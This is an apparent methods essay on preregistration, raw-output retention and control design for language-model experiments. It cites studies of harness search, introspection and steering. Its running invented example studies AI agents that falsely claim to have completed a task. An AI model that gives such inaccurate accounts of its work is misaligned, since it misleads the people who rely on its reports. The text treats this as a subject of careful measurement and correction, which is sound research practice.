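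In psychology, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, although researchers who preregister may also choose different questions.

### What to fix in advance

Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents asks researchers to commit to the following:

- the exact model version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", with the date of access and the sampling settings
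- every prompt, word for word
- limits on tokens, time and retries
- the primary outcome, which is the one measure that tests the claim, along with the statistical test and the decision rule
- the prompt and model version of any judge that scores the answers
- the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers
- the pilot history, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis

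The registration needs to fix the control prompts as well as the treatment. A researcher who registers only the treatment can still produce a content effect by rewriting the placebo until it performs badly. Exclusion rules also need to be registered, because dropping refusals can leave one arm with easier scenarios.

A plan can also allow for choices that depend on early results. Vaccaro's example is a rule that adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20 per cent. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) used two registrations instead. The first, before the pilot, fixed the data, wording and selection criteria. The second fixed the final settings after the pilot but before anyone had seen a response from the confirmation run.

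An experiment that compares explanations also needs entries for each rival's prediction and for the result that would count against the favoured explanation. For example, *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) studied groups of 32 copies of a small language model that exchanged messages about whether a claim was true. On false claims, the groups tended to settle on the wrong answer. Fukushima registered three explanations and tested them on three true claims and on four false claims made true by negation, as in "The polar bear population has *not* been growing". The explanations predicted the following final answers from the groups.

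| The group favours | True claims | Reworded false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the claim asserts | Right | Right |
| False content | Wrong | Wrong |
| What the model learned in training | Right | Wrong |

On average, 67 to 100 per cent of the agents ended with the right answer on the true claims, and 98 to 100 per cent on the reworded ones. Only the first explanation had predicted both results. Because the predictions were already recorded, Fukushima could not reinterpret the other two explanations to fit the results. But the result applies to one model, and a second model of similar size did not simply follow what the claims asserted.

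*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, also registered seven "hard falsifiers", outcomes that would count against its explanations. Two of them occurred. If a measurement or intervention failed its validity check, the study counted the prediction as neither a success nor a failure.

### A model registration

The researcher in the invented example could treat the first 400 scenarios as a pilot and register this plan for a new experiment.

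| Entry | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent makes fewer false claims of completion when it knows that people rely on its report |
| Pilot history | 400 scenarios with one model and one wording per prompt; 120 false claims with the plain prompt, 84 with care, 72 with people; no pilot scenario in the new test |
| Model | Full version name, settings and dates of access |
| Arms | Plain, neutral, care and people; 40 matched sets of paragraphs, attached in full |
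| Scenarios | 1,480 new ones, 37 per set of paragraphs, with one run in every arm |
| Budget | At most 4,000 thinking tokens per run, with a record of actual use |
| Primary outcome | Share of reports that falsely claim the whole task is complete |
| Scoring | One named judge model and an attached prompt; the judge sees the report and the true file counts, but not the agent's prompt |
| Exclusions | One retry if a run produces no report; after a second failure, the scenario leaves every arm |
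| Test | Care rate minus people rate, paired by scenario, with a standard error that allows for shared paragraphs |
| Support for the claim | 95% intervals above zero for both plain minus people and care minus people |
| Rival: request for accuracy | Equal rates for care and people, both below neutral |
| Rival: extra text | Equal rates for neutral, care and people, all below plain |
| Rival: longer reasoning | More thinking tokens with people than with care |
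| Evidence against the claim | For care minus people, a 95% interval below zero, or one that includes zero with a 90% interval inside ±5 points |
| Exploratory | Differences between individual paragraphs, and any pattern noticed in the reports |

The plan uses 40 sets of paragraphs because differences in wording add error. With the variation between wordings assumed earlier, 10 sets would give about a 68 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points, and 40 sets would give about a 77 per cent chance.

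To test whether longer reasoning explains the effect, the researcher could also register the pair of arms suggested earlier, in which both prompts tell the agent to go through all twelve files before it writes.

The last row separates exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns, from confirmatory analysis, which tests a prediction fixed in advance. For example, the researcher may find while exploring that only paragraphs with a named colleague reduce false claims. This pattern is worth reporting, but 40 paragraphs offer many chances to find one like it, so it needs a test on new scenarios.

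Registering only part of a plan can leave a result somewhere between confirmatory and exploratory. In one experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the researchers fixed the design before collecting data but settled the analysis rules after collection began. The main difference remained large under all the reported analyses, but they still advise against describing the result as preregistered confirmatory evidence.

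### Confirming on a model that does not exist yet

A researcher can try several versions of an experiment and then register only the one that worked. Vaccaro's template has a 

field for the pilot history, but readers have to trust that it is complete. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a protocol that depends less on trust. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Normally, only a model's developer can tune a prompt to it before it is available.

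The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It can name model families and set limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of unusable answers. It should also cover what happens if a developer retires a family or introduces a new one.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, was written by AI. In the second, they read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day did in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 setups that varied the wording, examples, sampling settings and number of items per prompt. They counted a result as manipulated if a model called at least 3 per cent of reviews AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53 per cent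 of pairs.

The researchers then checked whether the same setup also produced a false result on the next model released. They tested 20 models from four developers, 14 of which were released before the researchers registered their own study on 25 March 2026.

| Test | Manipulated results | Failed to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
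| Both tasks, first model after registration | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The totals above the last row already include its seven results, so those seven are not separate evidence. They came from GPT-5.4, which the registration did not list among the earlier models. With GPT-5.3, the previous release, the study's tables show five manipulated results. None of the five carried over to Grok 4.20, the first new model.

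On the diary task, 27 per cent of manipulated results carried over, but 24 per cent of all usable results crossed the threshold, so finding a successful setup on one model gave almost no advantage on the next. On the review task, 26 per cent carried over, compared with 12 per cent of all usable results, so some of the advantage survived.

The diary threshold of 53 per cent was also very low, since random guessing on 100 pairs would reach it about 31 per cent of the time. Only two of the 44 manipulated results reached 59 per cent, the score Thomas and colleagues give as significant at the 5 per cent level. The diary test therefore provides little evidence about false results strong enough to look significant.

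Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not give the same protection, because the researcher could search through the setups again on that model. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false result with at least one of the 11 setups. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, consider confirmation on the next model a stronger standard than their own frozen plans, which fixed the rules but did not prevent tuning to a particular model.

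The protocol's main drawback is that a real effect may also fail to appear in the next model. Thomas and colleagues tested for this by resampling the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55 to 95 per cent of pairs. The next model detected the difference about as often as the original model did on a fresh sample. But this effect was in the diaries, where any capable model could find it. When an experiment is about the model's own behaviour, the effect may exist in one model and not in its successor. For example, counting to 100 helped Claude Opus 4.5 with arithmetic but did not clearly help GLM-5.

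The researcher in the invented example should therefore register two confirmatory tests, one with new scenarios on the current model and one on the first eligible later model. If the people prompt succeeds only on the current model, the effect may be real but limited to that model. If it fails on both, the pilot result was more likely due to chance. The later model must make enough false claims for a reduction to be detectable, so the eligibility rule could require a false-claim rate of at least 10 per cent with the plain prompt on a separate set of scenarios.

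### What a registry proves and a hash does not

A registration is useful only if readers can check when it was written. Fukushima saved each prediction in a file before collecting the data for it, and recorded the file's time and hash in the project's own repository. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different code, so readers can check that a published prediction matches its hash. The hash doesn't show when the prediction was written, because someone could write the file and calculate its hash after the experiment. Fukushima describes these as local records, not a third-party registry.

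The first prediction failed, which makes the record more credible. Fukushima had predicted that groups could no longer settle on the wrong answer once agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. The registered test required wrong outcomes to fall below 20 per cent when at most a quarter of the agents started with the right answer, but they fell only from 98 to 75 per cent. Someone inventing a prediction afterwards would have little reason to choose one that failed. This argument does not apply to the registered test of three explanations for the groups' errors, because one explanation clearly won.

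A public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) gives a plan a date that the researcher does not control. *TypedCSIP* (2026) notes that OSF also keeps the original plan and creates a new record for each revision.

| Record | What it proves | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in the researcher's own files | The plan matches the hash | The date of the plan |
| Hash given a public timestamp after the run | The plan has not changed since the timestamp | That the plan came before the run |
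| Plan or hash in a public registry before the stated run | The plan existed by the registry's date | That the run had not already started |
| Public registration for an unreleased model | The plan existed before the model was publicly available | That the researcher had no early access |

*Shot noise can decide capacity comparisons of quantum models* (2026) used the second kind of record and acknowledges that the evidence for the order of plans and runs comes from its own files. Researchers can also use the third kind when they want to keep a plan private. For *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), the researchers deposited hashes of their study files with OSF at four milestones and made the registrations public later.

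Even a public registration may be too late. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) reports that OSF approved one of its five registrations only after the researchers had accessed the data. Readers can check for this by comparing the registry's date with the dates of the first runs. Fukushima could have obtained an independent date by depositing the same file in a registry before the experiment.

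Even with these records, a researcher could register ten plans and publish only the one that succeeded. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), OSF lets researchers keep a plan private for up to four years, while AsPredicted, another registry, has no time limit. OSF's limit at least makes unsuccessful plans public eventually. Thomas and colleagues add that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions.

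### Objections to registration

A registered experiment can still have a bad control. If the care paragraph left out the request for accuracy by mistake, registering its wording would preserve the mistake. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) calls a timestamp "a record, not a gate", because an honest researcher can register a poor design. The project's researchers also wrote a program to block publication of work without an earlier registration, but never connected it.

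Fukushima's first test had a design problem of this kind. The theory described where a group would settle after unlimited time, but the experiment stopped after eight rounds. In an eight-round simulation of the prediction, wrong outcomes fell below 20 per cent only when agents read about five messages each, not the predicted 6.4. The experiment would therefore have missed the predicted threshold even if the theory had been right. The prediction still failed, because at the lowest reading level the simulation had almost no wrong outcomes, while 75 per cent of the real groups' outcomes were wrong.

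Registration did not prevent the problem, but it gave readers a fixed criterion to examine. Simulating the planned analysis before registering would have revealed the mismatch. A sceptical colleague can also review the controls at that stage, when changing them does no harm. After the run, researchers still have to check that each arm received the intended text. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a registered study of prompts for speech transcription, included an audit to check this.

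Another objection is that planning slows exploration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that fast exploratory work has driven much of the progress in language technology, and that limiting it could do harm. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. They can also change a registered plan if they disclose and justify the change. Fukushima registered the test of the three explanations two days after registering the first prediction, so the delay can be short. Writing a full plan still takes real work, which is hard to justify before a researcher has a definite claim to test.

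A registered plan may also become outdated, because a developer can withdraw a model before the run or alter it without changing its name. Vaccaro therefore recommends recording access dates and keeping complete inputs and outputs. A plan can also name a replacement in case the model is withdrawn. Frequent releases also make the next-model protocol practical. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. A narrower rule, such as one developer's largest model, would lengthen the wait.

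## Keeping the original outputs, scores and failed rows

A registered plan records what researchers intended to do. To check whether they followed it, readers need to know what the model received, what it wrote and how the researchers scored its output. Researchers often discover a fault only after seeing the results, when they may already have overwritten the files they need to fix it. They should therefore keep the following records unchanged and put any corrections in new files.

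| Record | What researchers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every request, exactly as the model received it | Whether each arm got the intended text |
| Every raw output, with its token count and reason for stopping | Whether another scoring rule would give the same result |
| The original primary outcome and its result | Whether a later outcome replaced it |
| Every assigned run, including failures and retries | Whether missing runs favour one arm |
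| Every withdrawn result, with the date and reason | How and why the conclusions changed |

### Switching the outcome

Outcome switching means reporting a different outcome from the one named in advance, without telling readers. Trying many wordings and reporting only the one that worked carries the same risk.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each report with the trial's protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. The reports presented 74 of the 97 planned primary outcomes as primary, and they added 365 outcomes without declaring that they were new, more than five per trial. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23 of these letters, and two of the five published none.

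Planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, as some editors objected. CONSORT, the reporting guideline that Goldacre and colleagues applied, lets researchers change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change. The team therefore counted declared changes as correct reporting. They also added two outcomes to their own study at the end, and declared them. Editors at one journal replied that readers could compare the documents for themselves, but this comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

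The project did not measure how often a switch changed a trial's conclusion. In eight earlier studies that looked at this, switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

In AI experiments, an outcome can also change while keeping its name. In the invented example, suppose the researcher reads the results and then rewrites the judge's prompt so that "essentially finished" no longer counts as a claim to have completed the whole task. The paper can still report "false claims", but it now measures them differently. The researcher should report the result under the registered prompt first, then the new result with the reason for the change.

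### A rescue that replicated

The code that reads a model's answers can matter as much as the judge. Xu and Chen began their harness study with an apparent success that they later had to reinterpret. It came from a harness search, in which a program proposes changes to a model's harness and keeps those that raise the score. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had additional training on the biology of ageing and initially had 64 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. The search found a "rescue" that called the model again with reasoning turned off whenever the first call had used nearly all its tokens. The improvement held on a second batch of questions.

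Later audits found three problems:

- *The starting setup produced no answers.* On 556 new questions, the model ran out of tokens every time before it gave a readable answer. Almost any change that let it finish would have looked like an improvement.
- *A simpler setting worked as well.* Turning reasoning off from the beginning was 1.2 points more accurate than the rescue, with an interval from −2.8 to +5.2, and used 47 per cent of the tokens. The search had never tried this setting.
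- *The model had received the answers.* In every earlier call that they could check, the program had sent the question's reference answer to the model as if it were one of the model's own previous replies.

Replication could not reveal the leaked answers, because the same program made the calls for both batches. The researchers found the leak by comparing the server's count of prompt tokens with the count for the intended request, which differed by the length of the extra reply. They corrected the program before running the 556 new questions, so the first two findings do not depend on the leak.

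They then tested how often replication would miss this kind of fault by adding six known faults to a working pipeline, one at a time. In 9 of 20 usable combinations of fault and model, the fault distorted the score by more than 5 points on one set of questions and by nearly the same amount on another. The design made this outcome likely in seven of the nine. A faulty rule that changed some of the reference answers was more informative. It lowered one model's score by 14.5 points on the first set and 14.8 on the second, so a successful replication would have made the wrong score look reliable.

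Sending the reference answers raised another model's score by 14.2 and 16.4 points. The model trained on ageing scored 5.2 and 3.0 points lower with the answers than without them, though both differences could be due to chance. A leak therefore may not produce a suspiciously high score, so researchers need to compare the saved requests with the intended ones.

### Readable answers and better answers

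A score can rise because the model gives better answers. It can also rise because the scoring program can read more of them, since an unreadable answer counts as wrong. To separate the two causes, Xu and Chen sort the questions by which setup produced a readable answer.

| Which harness gave a readable answer | Questions | Correct with old | Correct with new | Contribution to the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
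| Only the new one | 60 | 0 | 30 | +15 |
| Both | 120 | 66 | 70 | +2 |
| Only the old one | 10 | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All questions | 200 | 72 | 100 | +14 |

Each contribution is the change in the number of correct answers divided by all 200 questions, so the contributions add up exactly:

14 = 15 + 2 − 3

Accuracy rose from 36 to 50 per cent, but only 2 of the 14 points came from better answers to questions where both harnesses gave readable answers. Accuracy among readable answers stayed at about 55 per cent (72 out of 130, then 100 out of 180).

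The extra readable answers are useful to someone who needs an answer, but they are weak evidence that the new harness improved the model's reasoning. They also do not show that the old outputs contained 30 correct answers that the old harness missed, because the model generated new text with the new harness.

In their first two studies, Xu and Chen used this method to compare a 512-token limit on reasoning and answer with a setting that turned reasoning off. They covered four models and three collections of questions. In 7 of the 12 combinations, turning reasoning off raised accuracy, and newly readable answers supplied more than 80 per cent of the contribution from questions that it answered readably. For a model called SmolLM3-3B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the gain was

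10.8 = 19.7 − 3.6 − 5.3

All of this gain came from newly readable answers, since the model did slightly worse on the problems that were readable both times.

The share of readable answers can also rise while accuracy falls. On the same problems, turning reasoning off raised the share of readable answers from Intern-S1-mini, another small model, from 48.0 to 99.8 per cent, but lowered its accuracy from 47.6 to 19.0 per cent. A researcher who reported only the share of readable answers would have mistaken this for an improvement.

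### Beating a constant answer

A large gain in accuracy may also mean little if the baseline is poor. In their second study, Xu and Chen used GEPA, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. They applied it to Qwen3-14B, a general model, on three kinds of questions about ageing. Two searches that started from an empty prompt gave the following accuracies.

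| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning off, before the search | 20.3 |
| First searched harness | 54.0 |
| Second searched harness | 54.5 |
| The most common answer to each kind of question | 53.9 |

Both harnesses gained about 34 points over the baseline, and the gains were almost as large on a separate set of questions. But a program that always gave the most common answer would have scored 53.9 per cent. The harnesses beat that by 0.1 and 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The intervals extend to leads of about 2 points, so a small advantage is still possible.

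The harnesses did better than always giving the same answer when they chose the older of two people, and worse when they estimated a person's age group, so they were not repeating one answer on every task. When predicting whether someone would survive for ten years, they said "yes" in 94.6 and 98.2 per cent of their readable answers. They scored 84.7 and 83.7 per cent on this task, where always answering "yes" would have scored 84.0 per cent.

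Testing a constant answer takes almost no compute, and some gains remain after comparison with one. In the third study, harnesses found by search for two small models classified the sentiment of financial news 16 to 20 points more accurately than the constant answer "neutral". They also clearly beat the models' original settings.

Behavioural experiments need the same check. In the invented example, an agent that always reported failure would never falsely claim to have finished. This is another reason to include some runs in which all twelve files are sound, because reporting failure would be wrong in those runs.

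### Deviation D001

Xu and Chen could not call their fourth study confirmatory because a record was missing. They tested whether a harness search favours the more common answer when its practice questions are unbalanced. They ran searches on questions with two possible answers, split either 50 to 50 or 80 to 20. In all four combinations of model and task, harnesses from the unbalanced searches correctly identified fewer cases of the rarer answer, by 12 to 18 points on average. The interval for this difference excluded zero in three of the four combinations.

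In their registered plan, Xu and Chen said they would commit a list of hashes, one for the text of each request, to their records before the first call of the replication stage. Instead, their program made a separate list just before each set of calls and saved it on the rented machine. They disclosed this before the stage began but did not class it as a deviation from the plan.

After the researchers had read the results, an independent review with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, found that their rules did class the lapse as a deviation. Under those rules, any recorded deviation made every result descriptive, so the researchers could report the estimates but not claim to have confirmed a prediction. They recorded the lapse as deviation D001 and ran the analysis again. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but the researchers withdrew the labels from 5 of 12 claims that had met the registered criteria.

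There is no sign that the missing lists changed any request, and the program saved every request before sending it. But without the lists, the study lacked evidence, fixed in advance, that the full set of requests had not changed since the replication stage began. The rule was severe, because a late list of hashes had the same consequence as a rewritten prompt. A plan could instead grade deviations by whether they might affect the outcome, but researchers would then have to choose the grade after seeing the results.

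Xu and Chen acknowledge that they already knew the outcome when they adopted the stricter reading. This is less worrying than a late decision to be lenient, because the stricter reading counted against their own claims. They also published both versions of the analysis, so readers can see which labels they withdrew. They will not release the run logs, which contain benchmark questions and model outputs, so outsiders cannot rescore the answers. Giving reviewers restricted access to the logs would allow rescoring without publishing the questions.

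### Rescoring responses that no longer exist

In the candidate-free study, which compared reading earlier solutions with a fresh attempt, Farmanfarmaian needed raw outputs that he had not kept. His program scored the first valid answer in each response. If the model mentioned that an earlier solution had reached 50 and then concluded that the answer was 42, the program would record 50. This could have biased the comparison against the arm in which the model read earlier solutions, because it had more answers to mention there.

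If he had had the original responses, he could have applied a new scoring rule without calling the model. Instead, he had to generate 1,416 new ones, one in each of three arms for each of the 472 sets of solutions. The third arm showed the model the final answers of the four solutions but not their reasoning. He scored each new response twice, by its first answer and by its final answer. The differences in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows.

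| Comparison | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading four wrong solutions, minus a fresh attempt | −11.8 | −15.9 |
| Reading sets with at least two correct solutions, minus a fresh attempt | +29.0 | +24.2 |
| Reading those sets in full, minus reading only their answers | +16.1 | +0.8 |

The harm from four wrong solutions and the benefit from several correct ones both remained. The harm also remained when he left out responses that reached the token limit. But the advantage of seeing the reasoning as well as the answers almost disappeared.

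The scoring error had mainly affected the arm that saw only answers, not the one he was worried about. In 24 of that arm's responses, the model had reached the correct result, but the program had picked out an earlier number from its working. Farmanfarmaian now treats the benefit of the reasoning as unresolved.

It is impossible to tell from the new responses how many of the original ones the program misread. But the same error probably inflated the advantage in both runs, because the first-answer rule produced similar figures, 17.7 points in the original run and 16.1 in the new one.

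Farmanfarmaian had registered the test before generating the new responses, including what would make him restate each conclusion. He also kept the original results as the main reference and reported the new scores separately. Other researchers who correct a score can follow similar rules:

- Keep the old scoring program, and apply the old and new rules to the same outputs in every arm.
- Decide before rescoring what result would make a claim fail.
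- Read the outputs on which the two rules disagree, without knowing which arm they came from.
- Print the corrected score beside the original, with the reason for the change and a note of which results the researchers had already seen.

The original score should remain the main result if the old scoring rule is defensible. If the rule is plainly wrong, the claim should be based on the corrected score, but readers still need the original to see how much the correction changed the result.

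### Refusals, cut-off answers and errors

Runs that produce no usable answer should stay in their assigned arm, with a label that describes what happened.

| What happened | Main analysis | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | Count refusals as a separate outcome | Compare refusal rates between arms |
| The output reached the token limit without an answer | Count as wrong in a test of accuracy, or as missing in a test of behaviour | Run every arm again with a higher limit |
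| The output ended normally but the program could not read an answer | The same | Read a sample and try a second scoring rule |
| A technical error prevented any output | Send the identical request again, up to a registered number of times | Compare error rates between arms |

Counting every unfinished answer as wrong can favour one arm of an experiment. When Farmanfarmaian tried a related model with more training in reasoning, 37 of 240 fresh attempts reached the token limit without an answer, while none did when the model read earlier solutions. Counting the 37 as wrong therefore lowered only the fresh attempts' score.

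In tests of behaviour, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and count a missing report as good behaviour. In the invented pilot, the agent made 84 false claims with the care prompt and 72 with the people prompt. Suppose that 12 of the runs with the people prompt had ended without a report, and that the researcher had counted them as free of false claims. If each of those reports would have contained one false claim, the people prompt would also have 84 and no advantage. The researcher should calculate the result twice, first assuming that none of the missing reports would have contained a false claim and then that all of them would. If the two results support different conclusions, the researcher has to include the missing reports in the stated conclusion.

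The registered plan for the invented example removes a scenario from every arm after two failures. This keeps the arms paired, but may leave an easier set of scenarios if hard ones fail more often. The researcher should therefore keep the removed scenarios and report the result with and without them. Xu and Chen did this with 525 rows they had left out because earlier work had used them or their answers might have leaked. Putting the rows back changed none of their 31 main verdicts in the first study, but changed two of the 16 on injected faults.

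Records of failed runs can be useful too. When one of Xu and Chen's checks stopped a run partway, they kept its 3,700 calls and restarted from the beginning. The new run reproduced all 3,700 exactly, which made it unlikely that they had kept rerunning the experiment until they got a result they liked.

### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Farmanfarmaian could replace his lost responses because anyone can download the model he used. Researchers who use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, may discover a scoring error after the developer has changed or retired the model. They can then rescore any outputs they saved, but they cannot generate new ones from the same model.

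A stable score is weak evidence that a hosted model has stayed the same. Xu and Chen ran one model with two versions of its output layer, the part that turns its activations into scores for the next token. In the five settings that gave readable answers, 26 to 34 per cent of answers differed between the versions, but accuracy never differed by more than 0.9 points.

Outputs can also differ when the developer has not changed the model. When Xu and Chen ran the same model on another type of graphics card, about 58 per cent of its outputs changed in at least one token. Its accuracy changed by at most a point, and all nine verdicts they checked stayed the same. Researchers who want to detect a change in a hosted model should first send a fixed set of requests several times within a short period, to learn how much the outputs normally vary. They can then send the same set during and after the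 experiment and look for a larger difference.

Researchers should run the arms during the same period and in random order. If all the care runs take place in May and all the people runs in June, a model update between the two could look like an effect of the prompt. If the model changes partway through, researchers should keep the completed runs, restart every arm on the new version and report the two versions separately. If they finished only the missing arm, they would be comparing two prompts on two different versions of the model.

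The same applies if a reviewer asks for another control after the developer has retired the model. A researcher who runs the new control on a later model needs to rerun all the original arms on that model too, and should report this as a new experiment beside the old one.

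## Repeating the comparison where the explanation is most likely to fail

Complete records let other researchers repeat an experiment exactly, but an exact repeat can also reproduce its defects, as happened with a leaked answer in the harness study. A repeat is more informative under conditions where a false explanation would probably fail.

Karl Popper argued that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) develops this idea into a condition for statistical tests. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false.

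In the invented example, suppose that mentioning the night staff does nothing, and that the people paragraph lowers false claims by 9 points only because it asks for accuracy. If the researcher compares the plain and people prompts again on 400 new scenarios, the people prompt will still do significantly better about 93 per cent of the time, so that result would be almost no evidence that mentioning the staff matters. If the researcher compares the care and people prompts instead, the people prompt will do significantly better only 2.5 per cent of the time, so that result would be good evidence.

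A test can be severe for one rival explanation and useless for another, such as longer reasoning in this case.

### Choosing what to change

| What changes | Example | Prediction if the agent is honest because people rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A model from another developer | Fewer false claims there too |
| The wording | New pairs of paragraphs by another writer | Fewer false claims with most pairs |
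| The dose | The staff rely on the report for one file, six or all twelve | Fewer false claims as reliance grows |
| A question the mechanism should not affect | Whether the report names the right folder | No change |
| The supposed cause | The same paragraph, except that the staff will check every file themselves | No reduction in false claims |

Repeating the comparison on another model is often the easiest option, but not the most severe test. A request for accuracy would probably reduce false claims on most models, so success on a second model would be weak evidence about the night staff, even if nobody could have tuned the prompt to that model. The final row is a harder test because it keeps almost the whole paragraph and removes only the reliance.

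### The claim about introspection

Research on introspection in language models contains examples of all five kinds of repeat. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report changes to their own activations. For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activations after a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result was a steering vector, which pushes the model towards the concept. He told the model that he would inject "thoughts" in half the trials, added the vector to the activations at one layer, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about.

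A trial counted as a success if the model coherently answered yes, named the concept, and claimed to detect it before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes cases where the model infers the injection from an odd word in its own answer. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. It never claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection.

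The model might have answered yes only to get a chance to talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18 per cent in 50 trials. He described the ability as highly unreliable and did not claim to have shown directly that the model represents its own state.

### Four framings and six documents

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed both the model and the wording. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, and injected the concept only while it processed a first exchange with fixed text. The transcript was identical with and without an injection, and the injection stopped before the question was asked, so any difference in the answer had to come from stored activations. They then measured the probability that the model's next word was "yes".

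The researchers crossed four framings with six documents. One framing correctly described an injection into the activations, another falsely described a change to the model's weights, a vague one asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, and a poetic one asked whether anything was echoing. The prompt contained either no document or one of these:

- an explanation of how a model could use its earlier activations, with the abstract of Lindsey's paper
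- Latin filler with the same number of tokens
- poetic text about attention
- a cheerful text about gardening
- a history of introspection in human psychology

With the correct framing and no document, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The explanatory document raised these figures to 0.8 and 39.9 per cent. Accuracy in the table below is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

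| Framing | No document | Explanatory document | Best other document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 70 | At most 57 |
| False | About 52 | 84 | At most 61 |
| Vague | 68 | At least 72 | 84 (Latin filler) |

With the vague framing, Latin filler gave the best accuracy. With the correct framing, placebo text helped much less than the explanation, so if the researchers had tested only that framing, they could have concluded that the model needed to know how introspection might work. The explanatory document worked at least as well when the prompt described the wrong kind of intervention as when it described the right one, so the model did not need an accurate account of what the researchers had done.

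Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training has taught the model to deny having inner states. A technical description may trigger this denial unless a persuasive document overcomes it, while a vague question may not trigger it. They did not test this explanation. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation for correct answers to the vague question: the injected concept may just be salient, so the model can answer correctly without registering the interference.

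The researchers repeated the grid on two larger models. On Llama 3.3 70B, the correct framing gave 75.2 per cent accuracy without a document, but adding the explanatory document lowered this to 37.9 per cent. With the document, the probability of "yes" rose to 97 per cent when there was no injection, and the accuracy figure implies that it was only about 73 per cent when there was one. The document apparently led the model to answer yes whether or not there had been an injection. On Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy with the explanatory document was 88.6 per cent, but other documents helped about as much.

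The claim that explaining introspection improves it therefore failed on one model and was no longer specifically supported on another. The researchers used different raw injection strengths on the three models (20, 10 and 2.5), which may explain some of the variation between them.

### Questions that should not change

If injection merely makes "yes" more likely, it should also affect answers to unrelated questions. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to such questions on Claude Opus 4.1. On Qwen-32B with the correct framing, answers to clear questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, moved by less than 0.2 points. But answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points. With several documents, they moved further than answers to the question about injection, though not with the explanatory document, where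 answers about injection moved by 39.1 points.

Questions with clear answers are a weaker control than they seem, because even a large change in the odds barely moves a probability that is close to zero. When the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent, the odds rose about 82-fold. If injection raised the odds by the same factor on a factual question with a 0.001 per cent probability of "yes", the probability would rise only to 0.08 per cent. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing changes in log-odds or by including questions on which the model is unsure.

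Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, compared log-odds in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Across 40 combinations of injection layer and strength, injection increased the preference for "yes" just as much on factual questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, as on the question about injection. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.999, and their average difference was indistinguishable from zero. The yes-or-no test therefore gave no evidence of introspection in this model.

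Hahami and colleagues then used a test that a bias towards "yes" cannot affect. They injected a vector into one of five sentences and asked the model which one. At the best layer and strength, the model chose correctly about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In a version with ten sentences, its accuracy averaged over all layers and strengths was only 16.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

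The best result is too high to come from picking the luckiest of many settings. But the injection may just draw the model's attention to the altered sentence, which would produce the right answer without the model recognizing that its state had changed.

### Random and reversed directions

Another kind of control changes the vector. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, propose a three-part rule for claims that a direction in a model's activations represents a concept. A direction for Paris, for example, should increase

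log p(Paris) − log p(Tokyo)

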